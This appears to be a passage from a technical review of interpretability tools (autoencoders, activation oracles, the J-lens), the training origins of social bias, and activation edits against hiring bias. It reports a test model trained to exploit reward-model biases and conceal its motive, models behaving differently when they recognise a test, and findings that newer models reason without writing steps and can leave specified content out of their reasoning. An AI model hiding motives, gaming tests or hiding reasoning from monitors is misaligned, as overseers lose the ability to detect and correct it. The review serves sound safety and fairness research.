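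The argument is stronger when researchers change how artificial a prompt seems. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Measured awareness also rose when they added a direction associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted it. The measure therefore seems to track something real, but a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test a fifth of the time. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long.

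A hiring model may recognize a pair of résumés that differ only in the name as a fairness test. A low bias score on such a pair could then partly reflect that recognition.

### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had given a hidden motive. Those researchers had first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of this behavior.

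Agents with the autoencoder could find it without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, didn't reliably help in any condition. They had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

Natural language autoencoders didn't help in every condition. Agents that could search only the pre-training documents found the fictional study almost at once, and the autoencoders' descriptions were close to a distraction. The descriptions also didn't help agents find many more of the individual habits. The layer mattered too, since descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model included particular habits but not the motive behind them.

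Two choices may have favoured the new method. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. Both choices are reasonable for a real audit, where investigators would have the model's weights, but they make the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

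### Invented details and leading questions

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking single claims.

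Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is thinking that way. This is a particular problem in studies of bias. If an activation contains only the name Tamika, the verbaliser might say that the candidate is Black even though the hiring model never made that inference, because the verbaliser is also a language model and presumably has many of the same associations. When a description mentions race, researchers therefore still need to run a patching experiment.

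Activation oracles make this problem worse in one respect, because the question put to them suggests an answer. These oracles are models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the user is a woman, and they are convenient when researchers know what they want to ask. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

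Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, avoid training a second language model. They leave the original model unchanged and insert its own activation into a prompt that asks what the activation means. Without training, this works badly, because a small change in the activation's scale can produce a fluent but baseless answer. They therefore train a small adapter that converts the activation before the model reads it. The simplest useful version is

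f(h) = αh + b

where α is one number and b is a vector. On Wikipedia topics that they had kept out of training, this version identified the right topic first 79% of the time, and a much larger adapter did so 94% of the time. The untrained method managed about 1%. Adapters could also recover the unstated middle step of some two-step questions.

On a separate task, labelling the features of sparse autoencoders, b alone accounted for about 85% of the best adapter's improvement. But b is the same for every activation, so it can't carry information about any particular one. It probably sets what sort of answer the model gives, so a plausible-sounding description is poor evidence that the method has read the activation correctly.

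### What the J-lens computes

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, can't invent a quotation, because its output is only a ranked list of tokens. It refines the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first estimate how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t would change the final layer at the same token and every later one, t′. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

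J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The result is one matrix per layer, which they apply before the model's final output step:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, so the top tokens are words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

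Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, illustrates the method by asking an open Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing any reasoning, and researchers can use the J-lens to look for the unwritten step, "spider". The tuned lens is less suitable because it tends to skip such steps.

### What the J-lens found

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine", then "seven" in later layers. Neither number appeared in the copied sentence.

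They also tested whether these representations affect what the model writes. When they asked the model to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked highly just before it answered. Swapping the J-lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers next split the model's full representation of each concept into two parts. The first part, built from 16 J-lens directions, held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder succeeded in 5%. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from influencing the J-lens directions in later layers, swapping it had no effect.

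They call the part of an activation that a few J-lens directions can describe the "J-space". They compare it to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities to the human version. Bergmann says many readers took the paper as a claim that Claude is conscious. Anthropic, however, says the results don't settle whether it feels anything.

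### Objections to the J-lens

The J-lens and the workspace theory need separate evidence, because the lens could be a useful tool even if the comparison with the brain is misleading. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, defines the lens and the J-space separately.

Researchers choose J-lens directions for their effect on the words a model writes, so it isn't surprising that changing those directions changes the words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and try to go further with the two-part swap experiment, but they rescaled both parts to the same size before comparing them. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so rescaling enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that J-lens directions have more effect for their size than the remainder does,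 but not that they account for most of the effect in normal use.

The boundary of the J-space is also partly a matter of choice. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its activations, so with enough J-lens directions researchers could probably build any activation. They usually allow up to 25 directions, a limit they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Like the other lenses, the J-lens has trouble with concepts that take several tokens to write, though researchers can extend it to cover some of them.

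A model can use a property that never appears in the J-lens, which is the main difficulty for studies of bias. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top tokens. It did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events took place. A hiring model might likewise respond to a candidate's race without any word for race appearing in the lens. Finding "Black" there would be a useful lead, but its absence wouldn't show that the model had ignored race.

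### Models that need less written reasoning

These methods have become more important during 2026 because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

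Safety researchers had raised the issue before OpenAI released Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors had asked developers in a 2025 paper to disclose this kind of change.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to better base models. Models that predict text more accurately after pre-training also reason better without writing out their reasoning, and some architecture changes also improve this ability. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve, though it calls its measures imperfect. Anthropic's interpretability team cites the same trend as a reason for its new priorities.

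Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to do this. By December, the UK institute found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute's tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out unprompted.

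Giving a yes-or-no verdict on a résumé is far easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, and models could probably do it without written reasoning long before Astra. So the written reasons were never a safe guide to simple decisions. Now researchers can no longer assume that the main steps of a complicated decision must appear in the text.

Name swaps still work because they depend only on the verdict. Researchers can also run the same prompt pairs with written reasoning switched on and off. A similar gap in verdicts in both conditions would suggest that the bias doesn't depend on the written steps, and researchers should then look for it in the activations at the end of the prompt. If the gap appears only when the model reasons in writing, they should instead test which written steps change the verdict.

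## When bias is learned during training

Researchers use the methods described so far on a finished model. If its developers saved checkpoints during training, researchers can run the same tests on each one to find when a bias appeared. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares this approach to embryology because it follows how a mechanism forms. Knowing when a bias appeared can also help developers remove it, since the timing can show whether it came from trillions of tokens of web text or from a much smaller set of example instructions.

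### Public checkpoints

Most companies release only finished weights, or none, so this work depends on a few open model families. Pythia has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the Pile. A training run takes 143,000 steps, and each step updates the weights after the model processes about 2 million tokens. The developers published 154 checkpoints per run: the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step after that.

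Researchers can't tell from one training run how much of a result is due to chance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the five smallest Pythia models nine more times each, with different random seeds. The seed determines the model's starting weights and how the software groups documents into batches. The new runs added about 7,000 checkpoints, but only for models of up to 410 million weights.

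The Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from each stage of OLMo 2's training, including the later ones. The 1B model processed 4 trillion tokens in pre-training and another 51 billion in a shorter stage called mid-training, then went through post-training.

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints from these and related models. They excluded three early checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B because, unlike the checkpoints around them, these performed like an untrained model. Anyone sampling only a few checkpoints could have mistaken one of these for a sudden loss of bias.

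### The steepest rise

Yahia and colleagues date a bias to the part of pre-training in which its score rises most sharply. For OLMo 2 1B, this was the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pre-training. The table shows the model's CrowS-Pairs score (how often it prefers the stereotyped sentence) alongside three tests of general ability. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and lower perplexity is better. Guessing gets about 25% on ARC, which contains science questions, and 50% on WinoGrande, which tests ambiguous pronouns.

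| Step | Share of pre-training | CrowS-Pairs | LAMBADA perplexity | ARC | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.1% | Extremely high | 23.7% | 51.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% | 13.6 | 25.5% | 50.6% |
| 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% | 6.6 | 32.0% | 58.6% |
| 1,907,359 | 100% | 59.7% | 4.8 | 37.0% | 65.7% |

The bias appeared much earlier than the 6.82% figure suggests. About two thirds of the total increase had happened by step 10,000, when the model's accuracy on ARC and WinoGrande was still at chance. In a separate run with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the bias score passed 50% at step 3,000, after about 6 billion tokens.

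Pythia 1B's score followed a similar path, passing 50% at step 4,000, but it fell first. On sentences about race, the score dropped from 44% to 26% in the first 64 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that models learn how common single words are before they learn which words go together, which may explain the drop. In their own runs, the models learned to match pronouns to the gender of a noun between steps 100 and 1,000. A strong preference for male words appeared suddenly at about the same time.

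### Word co-occurrence in the training text

Yahia and colleagues suspect that stereotypes arrive early because they are frequent patterns in the text, which a model has to learn in order to predict words at all. To test this, they measured how strongly the training text associates a group word u with a description v:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [c(u, v) · M / (c(u) · c(v))]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Here c(u) and c(v) are how many times u and v appear, c(u, v) is how many times u appears within 40 words of v, and M is the total number of words. The researchers added 1 to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

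Suppose a billion words of text contain "Italy" 100,000 times, "lazy" 20,000 times and "diligent" 5,000 times. "Italy" appears near "lazy" 320 times and near "diligent" 40 times. The PMI is log₂(160) ≈ 7.3 for "lazy" and log₂(80) ≈ 6.3 for "diligent". The difference of 1 means that, after adjusting for how common each word is, "Italy" appears near "lazy" twice as often as near "diligent".

For each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no positive correlation in the untrained models. From step 2,000 on, the correlation was significantly positive in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Post-training largely preserved it.

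The paper plots the size of this correlation but doesn't give the number, and a significant correlation can still be small. With around 2,000 sentence pairs, a correlation of about 0.05 would be significant. The paper's much higher figures, from 0.80 to 0.96, are correlations between the overall bias score and LAMBADA performance across checkpoints. Any two measures that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly, so those figures are weak evidence of where the bias comes from.

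A stronger test is to change the training text. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) describes small transformers, with two to six layers, trained on Wikipedia plus controlled amounts of stereotyped text. Some biases, such as those about sexual orientation, grew disproportionately, so the number of stereotyped sentences in a corpus probably isn't enough to predict how biased the model will be.

### Ten random seeds

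Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia 410M models that differed only in their random seed. All ten followed a similar path during training, and their final scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. But their scores on sentences about physical appearance ranged from 45.83% to 65.28%, so one model looks mildly anti-stereotyped on this measure and another clearly stereotyped.

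Chance could explain most of this spread. The benchmark has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, so 19.44 points is a difference of 14 pairs. If ten models with the average score answered each pair independently at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points and would typically span about 18 points. The actual standard deviation was 5.9. The scores for race (508 pairs) and gender (320 pairs), which are based on more pairs, varied less, with spreads of 6.7 and 4.4 points. Van der Wal and colleagues likewise attribute the variation in their gender scores to unreliable benchmarks rather than to real differences in bias.

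Training problems may account for some of the variation in the overall score. The two lowest CrowS-Pairs totals, 48.84% and 50.09%, came from seeds 4 and 3, which van der Wal and colleagues had identified as outliers because their training error spiked and their accuracy on ordinary tasks was unusual. Leaving them out reduces the spread of the overall score from 3.94 to 2.02 points. A CrowS-Pairs score of almost exactly 50% is not enough to show that seed 3 is the fairest model, because its StereoSet score, 57.88%, is close to the average.

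### Twenty-five data recipes

To study the training text, Yahia and colleagues used 25 models from DataDecide, a collection of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens each. The models share a design but differ in their data recipe, meaning the sources of the text and how the developers filtered it. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.00% to 59.75%, and StereoSet scores from 59.35% to 63.68%.

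Some recipes removed one source from Dolma 1.7, a large mixed corpus. Removing Reddit moved gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two. Removing FLAN, a collection of example tasks and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance.

One reason for these mixed effects is that a source can be more stereotyped than the rest of the corpus about one topic and less stereotyped about another. Because the token budget is fixed, the model trains on more text from the other sources when one is removed. Suppose Reddit supplies 20% of the relevant sentences. On Reddit, 80% of the sentences about gender and 40% of those about religion fit a stereotype, compared with 60% for both in the other sources. The whole corpus is then 64% stereotyped about gender (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60) and 56% about religion.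 Without Reddit, both figures become 60%, so gender bias falls and religious bias rises.

Chance could produce the same pattern, though, because the comparison uses only one seed per recipe. If these models vary with the seed as much as the smaller Pythia models do, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs, and no removal changed the overall score by more than 0.9 points. Every removal raised the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance, but this could be because all of the comparisons share the same full-Dolma model. If that one run happened to score low in this category, every removal would appear to increase the bias.

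Filtering had larger effects. Developers often keep only the documents that a classifier rates as high quality. Keeping the top 10% raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another, DCLM-Baseline. The largest difference came from keeping only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated as most educational. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.15% to 52.00%, well beyond the usual variation between seeds, although the StereoSet score fell by only 1.95 points. This is the best evidence in the study that developers can reduce a bias score by changing the pre-training data, but it needs repeating with more seeds.

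### Patching between a base model and its post-trained version

OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 59.7% of CrowS-Pairs at the end of both pre-training and post-training. But a model could keep the same score while computing its preferences differently.

Yahia and colleagues checked for this with activation patching. They corrupted each prompt by adding noise to the word naming the group, such as "Italy", and measured the normalised indirect effect of restoring each activation. The restored activation normally comes from the same model, but in cross-model patching it comes from the other version, so a base-model activation goes into the post-trained model, or the reverse. If post-training had changed how the model represents Italy, an activation from the other version should restore less of the preference.

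The researchers first had to find the right base model. The released OLMo 2 1B base model turned out not to be the one the institute had post-trained. Its weights had a cosine similarity of almost exactly zero with those of the post-trained model, compared with 0.995 for the last mid-training checkpoint. Patching between the released base and post-trained models would therefore have compared unrelated networks.

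The experiments covered gender, race and profession stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The effects followed very similar patterns across layers before and after post-training, and never differed by more than 0.17. Restoring the activation at the group word after the first layer brought back 58% to 82% of the lost preference. Using the activation from the other version of the model (before or after post-training) changed the result by at most 0.024.

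That last result isn't surprising, because after only one layer the activation at "Italy" still mostly represents the word itself, and post-training had barely changed the weights. The similar curves in later layers are better evidence that post-training preserves the locations. The noise removed only part of the preference, between 40% (for gender in OLMo) and 85% (for race in Qwen). The experiment can't locate the rest, which may come from things unrelated to the group, such as one description being more common than the other.

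The locations differed between model families. Restoring the MLP outputs in the first few layers brought back 75% of the lost gender preference in Qwen and 59% in Llama, but only 14% in OLMo. Restoring the attention outputs in those layers brought back 78% in Qwen, 8% in OLMo and 1% in Llama.

The strength of the preferences changed modestly. The table shows the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

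| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

Only three of these changes are statistically distinguishable from zero: gender and profession in OLMo, and profession in Qwen. All three are increases, so this experiment gives no clear evidence that post-training weakened any of the stereotypes.

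### Stable layers and unstable edges

These results seem to conflict with studies of bias circuits, in which further training sometimes replaced most of the important connections, or edges. When Prama and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on Shakespeare, the model kept only 2% of its top-ranked ingroup edges.

The two findings may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Yahia and colleagues restored everything the model held at one position and layer, which combines the contributions of many components. Prama and colleagues checked whether particular edges stayed in the top 300, out of more than half a million. For example, two heads in the same layer might carry information about the group, with effects of 0.6 and 0.4 before fine-tuning and 0.4 and 0.6 afterwards. The layer's total effect would still be 1.0, but a list of only the top head would contain a different head.

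Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, and the studies differ in other ways. Llama-2 7B is several times larger than the patched models, and training on Shakespeare is very different from training on instructions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning strengthened existing circuits and another in which it altered them, depending on the task and on how well the model already performed it. Researchers could settle the question by ranking the edges in the same pairs of models that Yahia and colleagues patched, and repeating each search on new prompts to see how much the ranking changes by chance.

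### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues studied the origins of 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring and the framing effect. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets that the models' developers had used to fine-tune them. They fine-tuned each base model on each dataset separately, a method they call cross-tuning, and used three seeds for each combination, giving 12 models.

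If the biases come from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases. If they come from pre-training, models with the same base should. To compare the two, the researchers treated each model's bias scores as a vector and grouped the vectors in both ways. For each model they calculated a silhouette score:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the other models in its own group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

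The average was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by base, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. The base model therefore mattered more than the dataset, but 0.104 is still low. Models with different bases were only about 12% further apart, on average, than models with the same base. When the researchers used separate scores for each test scenario, grouping by instruction data also did significantly better than chance.

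Two of the biases became visible only after fine-tuning, but the pre-trained base model largely determined their direction. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero on these tests. After each was fine-tuned on its original dataset, OLMo scored −0.13 for the certainty effect and −0.32 on one test of belief bias, while T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most models kept the sign associated with their base model, negative for OLMo and positive for T5.

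The differences attributed to pre-training in this comparison could also come from architecture and size, which differ between OLMo and T5. The researchers also fine-tuned with LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added weights, but may limit how far the instruction data can change a model. However, they found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B, which are much more alike in design than OLMo and T5.

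### Tracing a component to its training examples

Checkpoints show when a mechanism formed but not which texts produced it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular component, such as an attention head. They start with a score, f, for how well the component does its job. The influence of a training example z is then

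influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the model's loss on the example z, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the component's own weights. H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Emphasizing z slightly more in training would shift the component's weights by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹∇L(z), and combining this shift with ∇f gives the expected change in the score. H is too large to invert exactly, so the researchers use an approximation.

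They tested the method on induction heads, which copy repeated patterns, in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million weights. The heads formed later when the models were retrained without the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, and sooner when those examples were included twice. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had almost no effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and a meaningless string of the letters "Aczg" repeated.

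Chen, Luo and Pan focus on these basic heads and don't trace a social bias. A bias researcher could replace f with a score for how strongly a head passes a candidate's gender to the verdict, then read the training texts that most influence that score. This could show whether the head learned to do so from job advertisements, news stories or something less obvious.

However, deleting those texts might not remove the bias. In the retraining experiments, the induction heads eventually reached about the same strength whether or not the influential examples were included. They developed to some extent even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples. Deleting a small part of the training text may likewise fail to prevent a stereotype that appears throughout it.

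### Does debiasing have to happen in pre-training?

Yahia and colleagues provide evidence that the usual kinds of post-training left most of the measured stereotypes in place. They conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pre-training, a stage that Thaler and colleagues (2024) also emphasise in *How far can bias go?*, which traces gender stereotypes about occupations from training data to finished models. The evidence doesn't show that such changes are required. Yahia and colleagues tested models as their developers had released them and didn't try post-training designed to remove the stereotypes, so a bias that a model learns early may still be easy to remove later.

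Reducing bias during pre-training is also difficult. Developers can't rely on finding a random seed that yields a less biased model, and removing a data source may reduce one bias while increasing another. Cleaning only the early data probably wouldn't help much. The stereotypes appear in the first few thousand steps because the text contains them, and the model could still learn them later from trillions more tokens of similar text.

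The conclusion also depends heavily on tests that compare the probabilities of two sentences. People mostly use post-trained models to produce answers, and those answers can change even if the probabilities don't. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four versions of OLMo 3 7B to write stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying the person's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the story was about a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote about a woman half the time, the model after reinforcement learning would do so 76% of the time.

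Part of this change may come from the prompts, because the base model had to continue a description while the other versions followed an instruction. The three post-trained versions got the same prompts, but the differences between them are within the margin of error. Gadhia and colleagues also couldn't trace the change to the fine-tuning data, where female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones and most mentions of the occupations were about men.

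The models still followed occupational stereotypes, writing secretaries as women far more often than carpenters. Post-training therefore changed the overall balance of men and women more than it changed the differences between jobs. When the prompt specified a gender, post-training made stories about men considerably more varied in content. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after supervised fine-tuning, and those from later versions were not significantly more varied than the base model's. Researchers who relied on CrowS-Pairs could miss both changes.

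The models are also small. Yahia and colleagues measured bias scores in models with up to 13 billion weights and did their patching in models with about 1 to 1.5 billion. The most capable current models are much larger, and their post-training may change them more. To find out which stage matters more, researchers could pre-train one model on ordinary text and another on filtered text, then post-train copies of each with and without examples designed to reduce bias. Testing all four on résumés with swapped names would show whether filtering the pre-training text reduces bias more than targeted post-training alone.

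## Removing a bias by editing activations, with hiring as the example

An employer who discovers that a model favours one group can't retrain it. The usual remedy is to tell the model in the prompt not to discriminate. Researchers with access to the model can also change its activations as it processes each résumé, without changing its weights. Karvonen and Marks tested both remedies.

### Where anti-bias prompts failed

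The researchers took 111 IT résumés and made versions of each with names and pronouns signalling a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal, while another told it neither to discriminate against historically disadvantaged groups nor to favour them. On the plain version of the task, these instructions seemed to prevent bias.

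The four instructions stopped working when the prompt included text from Meta's careers page. Averaged over the instructions, the racial gap in interview rates was 6.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.9 for Claude 4 Sonnet, always in favour of Black candidates. The largest average gap for any model was about 12 points. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. No instruction was best for every model. With the one that ruled out favouritism in both directions, Mistral Small 24B had its smallest racial gap (4.1 points, against 13.0 to 14.9 with the others), but Gemini had its second largest (10.8).

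Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting it hardly changed them. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. Asking for brief reasons before the verdict almost eliminated Gemini's gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back to about 7 points. Karvonen and Marks conclude that bias depends on unpredictable interactions between parts of the prompt.

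Much of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that the added details partly exposed a preference the models already had. A small preference changes few verdicts when a model accepts nearly everyone, and many more when it accepts about half. With Meta's details, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40% and Gemma-3 12B's from 86% to 54%, and these two had the largest gaps of the open models. The other two open models still accepted about 80% or more and had gaps below 4 points. Gemini's acceptance rate similarly fell from 87% to 47% when it was told to accept only the top 10%. Lower acceptance rates can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of candidates on the plain prompt with a gap of only about 1 point. Comparing logit differences on the two prompts, rather than acceptance rates, would help settle the question in the open models.

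### The 63 reversed decisions

The models' written reasons didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then examined a setting where Claude 4 Sonnet accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name changed the model's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning again never mentioned race or gender. In the Williams and Baker pair, the model called a government and military career transferable for Williams but counted it against Baker.

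Some of the 63 reversals probably reflect sensitivity to any change of name rather than discrimination, because they cover more than half of the résumés while the net gap was only 10 to 11 points.

### Deriving the edit

To build the edit, Karvonen and Marks first computed a direction for race and another for gender at each layer, using short synthetic decision scenarios from a 2023 dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. These scenarios are very different from real résumés, so using them also tested whether the directions transfer.

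For race, let r₊ be the average activation over texts about one group and r₋ the average over texts about the other. The researchers subtract one from the other and divide each entry by σ, the standard deviation of that entry across activations, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero:

d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001)

This scaling stops entries that vary a lot for other reasons from dominating the direction. They then rescale d to length one and find the midpoint between the two groups along it:

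u = d / ‖d‖

b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

Finally, they move each activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

As an example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. The group averages are (3, 1.5) and (1, 0.5), and the standard deviations are 4 and 1.5. The difference between the averages is (2, 1). Dividing by the standard deviations gives about (0.5, 0.67), and the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The averages have projections of 3 and 1 on this direction, so the midpoint is 2. A résumé with the activation (2, 2) has a projection of 2.8, close to the first group's average. The edit subtracts 0.8 times the direction, which gives (1.52, 1.36), whose projection is the midpoint, 2.

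Karvonen and Marks apply this at every token and layer, subtracting the shifts for race and gender together. If the two directions aren't perpendicular, each shift also slightly moves the activations along the other direction.

### Adding, zeroing and affine editing

This method is called affine editing. The table compares it with two alternatives, using the same direction and two candidates with projections of 2.8 and 1.2.

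| Edit | Formula | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector (here −u) | v − u | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Zeroing | v − (v · u) u | 0 | 0 |
| Affine editing | v − (v · u − 2) u | 2 | 2 |

Adding a vector, often called steering, shifts every candidate by the same amount, so the difference of 1.6 between these two remains. Steering is better suited to changing a model's general tendency. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* describes such a change in a modified version of the same hiring task, using a direction that separates statements by experts from statements by novices. Adding this direction raised Gemma-2 2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%.

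Zeroing and affine editing both erase the difference between the candidates. The group averages are 3 and 1, so zeroing moves every candidate to 0, outside the range between the averages, where the model's activations may rarely fall. Affine editing also zeroes, but then adds back the midpoint, which puts every candidate at 2. In early tests, zeroing worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest this happened because Gemma-3's activations are unusually large. If its midpoints are far from zero, zeroing would change its activations a lot.

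### Results on four open models

The table shows racial gaps in percentage points before and after the edit, calculated from the published acceptance rates and averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive gap means Black candidates were accepted at a higher rate, and a negative gap means White candidates were. The last column gives the change in accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test.

| Model | Meta, names | Meta, colleges | General Motors, selective | MMLU |
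|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 | −3.71 |

Karvonen and Marks describe the remaining bias as typically under 1% and always under 2.5%. This is true of the averages, but gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out when averaged. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap after the edit ranged from 3.2 points in favour of White candidates to 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates, depending on the instruction. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit increased one gender gap in favour of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points.

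The college results are the best evidence that the edit transfers. These résumés had no names, but each listed membership in a college's alumni technology network. Directions from an unrelated dataset still removed most of the gap, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college. In Gemma-3 12B, though, the edit overshot and left a 2.1-point gap in favour of candidates from Georgetown and Emory.

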